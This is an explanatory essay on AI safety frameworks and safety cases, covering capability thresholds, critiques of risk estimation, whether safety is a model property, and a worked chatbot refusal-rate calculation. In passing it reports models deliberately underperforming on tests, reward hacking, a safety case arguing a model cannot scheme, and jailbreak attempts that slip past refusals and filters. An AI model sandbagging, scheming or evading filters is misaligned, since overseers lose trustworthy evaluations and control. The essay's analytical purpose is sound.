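OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so the test can no longer measure improvement.

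OpenAI released the model anyway, so its claim that the release was safe can't depend on a lack of ability. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and monitoring among the new restrictions. OpenAI also planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. As with CB-1, the safety argument is about controls around the model. The evidence can also change after release. After 19 days, OpenAI noted in the system card that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put the new results in an appendix.

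Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a safety case before launching the model externally. It has extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The April 2026 version of the framework adds lower levels that trigger an assessment before a model reaches a critical one (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

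For Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier model, Google DeepMind tried to estimate the harm from scenarios involving weapons of mass destruction, using published research, case studies and expert surveys. It calls the estimates "highly uncertain" because historical data is scarce. It uses them to decide which scenarios to study first and to get a rough idea of the scale of harm.

### Do the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence?

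The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines five company frameworks published between 2023 and 2025. It is part of a MIRI series whose authors speak only for themselves.

Collman and colleagues show where companies present estimates as facts. Where Google DeepMind described protections for models that "pose risks of severe harm", for example, they insert "we assess to" before "pose". The difference matters because a test gives a lower limit on what a model can do. Users may find better prompts later, and a model may deliberately do badly in the test.

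Collman and colleagues mainly complain that none of the frameworks states how much risk is acceptable or describes a way to estimate how much remains. They want companies to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, failing to detect it, and failing to protect against it. Suppose a company put these at 5%, 5% and 10%. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 19%, well above any of the three alone. Outsiders would certainly dispute such numbers, which Collman and colleagues say is largely the point of publishing them.

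The companies have since partly answered the criticism. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and published an independent review by METR alongside it. Anthropic said in a later report that it wrote such arguments to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of capability. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of the periodic reports at first but now welcomes them because Anthropic uses them to reveal problems it didn't have to disclose.

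The overall ratings are still words. Companies can fairly object that a precise figure would be misleading, because experts disagree widely even about one step of a cyberattack. But they could publish a wide range, which would convey that uncertainty better than "low" does.

Collman and colleagues hold themselves to a looser standard. They write that if anyone creates superintelligence at the current level of understanding, disaster is the most likely outcome, and that seeing this shouldn't require a detailed formal risk assessment. Gaps in a company's framework show that its reassurance is poorly supported, but showing that catastrophe is more likely than not requires a separate argument.

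### Measurement models and the right to set a threshold

*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes treating a safety framework as a measurement model. Catastrophic risk is the unobservable quantity, test results and expert findings are its indicators, and the safety level assigned to a model is the score. Researchers can then ask whether the level reflects the risk (validity) and whether different assessors would assign the same level (reliability).

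The ratings of Mythos 5.1 show why reliability is worth checking. Three chemistry experts used the same scale, and one gave the model the lowest possible score while the other two put it near the top. Each had developed a scenario with the model, so the experts may have disagreed about its abilities, the scenarios may have differed in difficulty, or some experts may have been better at using the model. A study in which several experts rate the same conversations could separate these explanations.

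Kasirzadeh analysed the first version of Anthropic's framework, which the company has since replaced, but some of the criticisms apply more widely. One is that several models could each fall below a threshold but together exceed it. Another is that AI could indirectly cause a catastrophe, for example through an arms race. Kasirzadeh also found no rigorous justification for the framework's definition of a catastrophe, which mentioned thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, much higher thresholds than those in California's law.

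Better measurement can't determine where such a line belongs. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public should decide this through democratic institutions, and that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the decision. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with estimating the risk.

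For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸. In a city of one million people, that is 100 deaths a year at the limit and one death per century at the target. (The quoted passage converts the target to 0.1 deaths a year per million people, which is ten times too high.) Figures like these make a safety claim much easier to dispute than the phrase "low but not negligible" does.

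Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military AI. They accuse the industry of "safety revisionism", which means replacing established safety terms and methods with vaguer ones to speed up adoption. They also describe existential risks as speculative. Collman and colleagues fear those risks most, but both groups object that companies are proceeding without an agreed level of acceptable risk.

Even if a government adopted a limit of 10⁻⁸ tomorrow, nobody could yet show that a general-purpose model met it for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. The limit would still be useful because it would make clear how far the evidence falls short.

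### Is safety a property of the model?

The companies' arguments rely heavily on the controls around a model, so it is unclear what a safety score for the model alone can mean. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a safety question without specifying where and how people will use the model.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about a work deadline that links to a malicious page, and the model never receives that page. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, so training it on more examples wouldn't solve the problem. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

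Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. They also recommend measuring marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it. They think expert attacks on a model should give early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They want outside groups to run these attacks, because a developer has little reason to look for dangers it can't fix. OpenAI's finding about Astra is such a warning, although the company was assessing its own product.

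They apply the argument mainly to misuse and expect it to hold less strongly for accidents and reward hacking. They also make an exception for material that is harmful in any context, such as sexual images of children, which a model should always refuse to produce. They still see some value in work on models.

O'Keefe, in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but objects to the general rule that safety belongs to whole systems, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, and that finding the best place for each takes skill. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and differ mostly over how many exceptions the rule has.

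Anthropic's products provide evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety belongs to whole systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share an underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic therefore considers the same weights suitable for the public in one configuration but not in the other.

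Safeguards outside the model can also fail while the model stays the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters that the company had not noticed earlier and that led it to revise a risk rating for chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web reports that Mythos Preview was available for about two weeks through an access path without the filters that block dangerous biology. Testing the model's refusals would not have revealed either problem.

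The 2026 incidents support both sides. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were deliberately running without cyber safeguards, which was a system-level choice. But in Anthropic's later imitation exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often than Sonnet 5 in the same surroundings, so that difference must come from the models. If somebody steals a model's weights, the company's filters and account checks don't go with them, so only protections built into the model can still help.

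### Upstream and downstream safety

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) names the two kinds of work. Upstream safety concerns a general model's capabilities and the controls its developer adds, before anyone knows all the uses. Downstream safety is traditional engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home might hurt a frail resident who moves unexpectedly, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In a factory, maintenance workers might be most at risk, and the most important control could be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

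The benefit or harm of a capability such as hacking depends on the application, so in downstream terms the capability isn't a hazard or a failure. McDermid and colleagues point out that a model able to run copies of itself might use them to cause harm, search for signs of cancer or make pictures of cats. Capability tests can still suggest which hazards to look for.

Assessing a component for every possible use is difficult even with simple machines. McDermid and colleagues mention a flat electric motor that a car might have on each wheel or only on the rear axle. The consequences of a motor failure differ between the two designs. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

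Downstream engineers also look for common mode failures, in which several parts fail in the same way at the same time. For example, a filter built from a copy of the model it protects might miss the same disguised requests that the model misses, and so add little protection.

### What a safety case adds to a score

Downstream engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They state the use, list the hazards, explain why the evidence for each step supports the conclusion, and record the known gaps. A refusal rate can be one piece of that evidence. Guaranteed Safe AI would replace some of the evidence with proofs, but engineers would still have to state the use and the acceptable harm.

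AI developers have borrowed the idea and use several types of argument, which McDermid and colleagues summarize. Developers can argue that the model can't cause the harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), or that the model wouldn't cause it even if it could (trustworthiness). Anthropic makes an inability argument for CB-2 and a control argument for CB-1, and its claims about misalignment combine all three types. A refusal rate is irrelevant to an inability argument, and it can support a control argument only if refusals are among the controls.

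Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the method. Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers there and elsewhere start a safety case early in development and maintain it until the system is retired. Safety cases for AI mostly justify a single decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and that tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence. They also criticize a published template for AI safety cases in which test evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", without an argument to connect the two.

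The comparison with engines has limits, since engineers can calculate the stress on a blade but can't yet derive a model's behaviour from its training. Developers still make training decisions that matter. Anthropic, for example, chose the version of Mythos 5 that hadn't practised on impossible tasks. If it had begun a safety case during training, it would have had to justify that choice before anyone saw the final test scores.

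Safety cases can also become a formality, which engineers call "paper safety". The AI researcher Greenblatt objects that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risks, collected throughout development.

Outside review is another protection. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined a public safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model could not scheme, meaning work covertly against its developers. They found substantial new concerns that affect the safety case's scope. They note that developers who write their own safety cases may look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and have a stake in the conclusion.

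### A 98% refusal rate in a pharmacy's safety case

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about medicines, in about 2 million conversations a year. One hazard is that somebody uses it to learn how to turn cold medicine into an illegal drug. The pharmacy and its regulator agree to tolerate this at most once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. With invented figures, this part of the safety case might look as follows:

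| Step | Figure | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who ask for such help | 100 a year | Records from a trial | A publicized jailbreak could attract more |
| Model fails to refuse | 2% | 10 failures in 500 test requests | The true rate could be about 3.4% |
| Filter misses the harmful answer | 50% | Test on answers that got past the model | New disguises may fool both more often |
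| Person buys enough medicine | 5% | Records of purchase limits | Other shops may have weaker limits |

If everyone tries once, the expected number of cases is

100 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.05 a year

or one every 20 years, which is within the limit. At the upper figure of 3.4% for failed refusals, it is 0.085, which is still acceptable. The filter catches 90% of harmful answers in its developer's own test, but the pharmacy can't use that figure, because the answers that reach the filter are the ones that already fooled the model. Using it would make the estimate five times too low.

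The calculation no longer holds if people can keep trying. Each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both the model and the filter. If each person makes 20 independent attempts, their chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%, and the expected number of cases rises to about 0.9 a year, nine times the limit.

Improving the model's refusal rate from 98% to 99.5% wouldn't be enough, because about 0.24 cases a year would remain. Blocking each person after two attempts would cut the figure to just under 0.1 with the original model, provided that people can't open new accounts. The pharmacy would have to test that assumption too, and there would be almost no margin for error in the refusal rate.

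The safety case also has to cover customers who ask ordinary questions. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one of every 100,000 conversations, it will do so about 20 times a year, and the refusal rate does not measure those errors.
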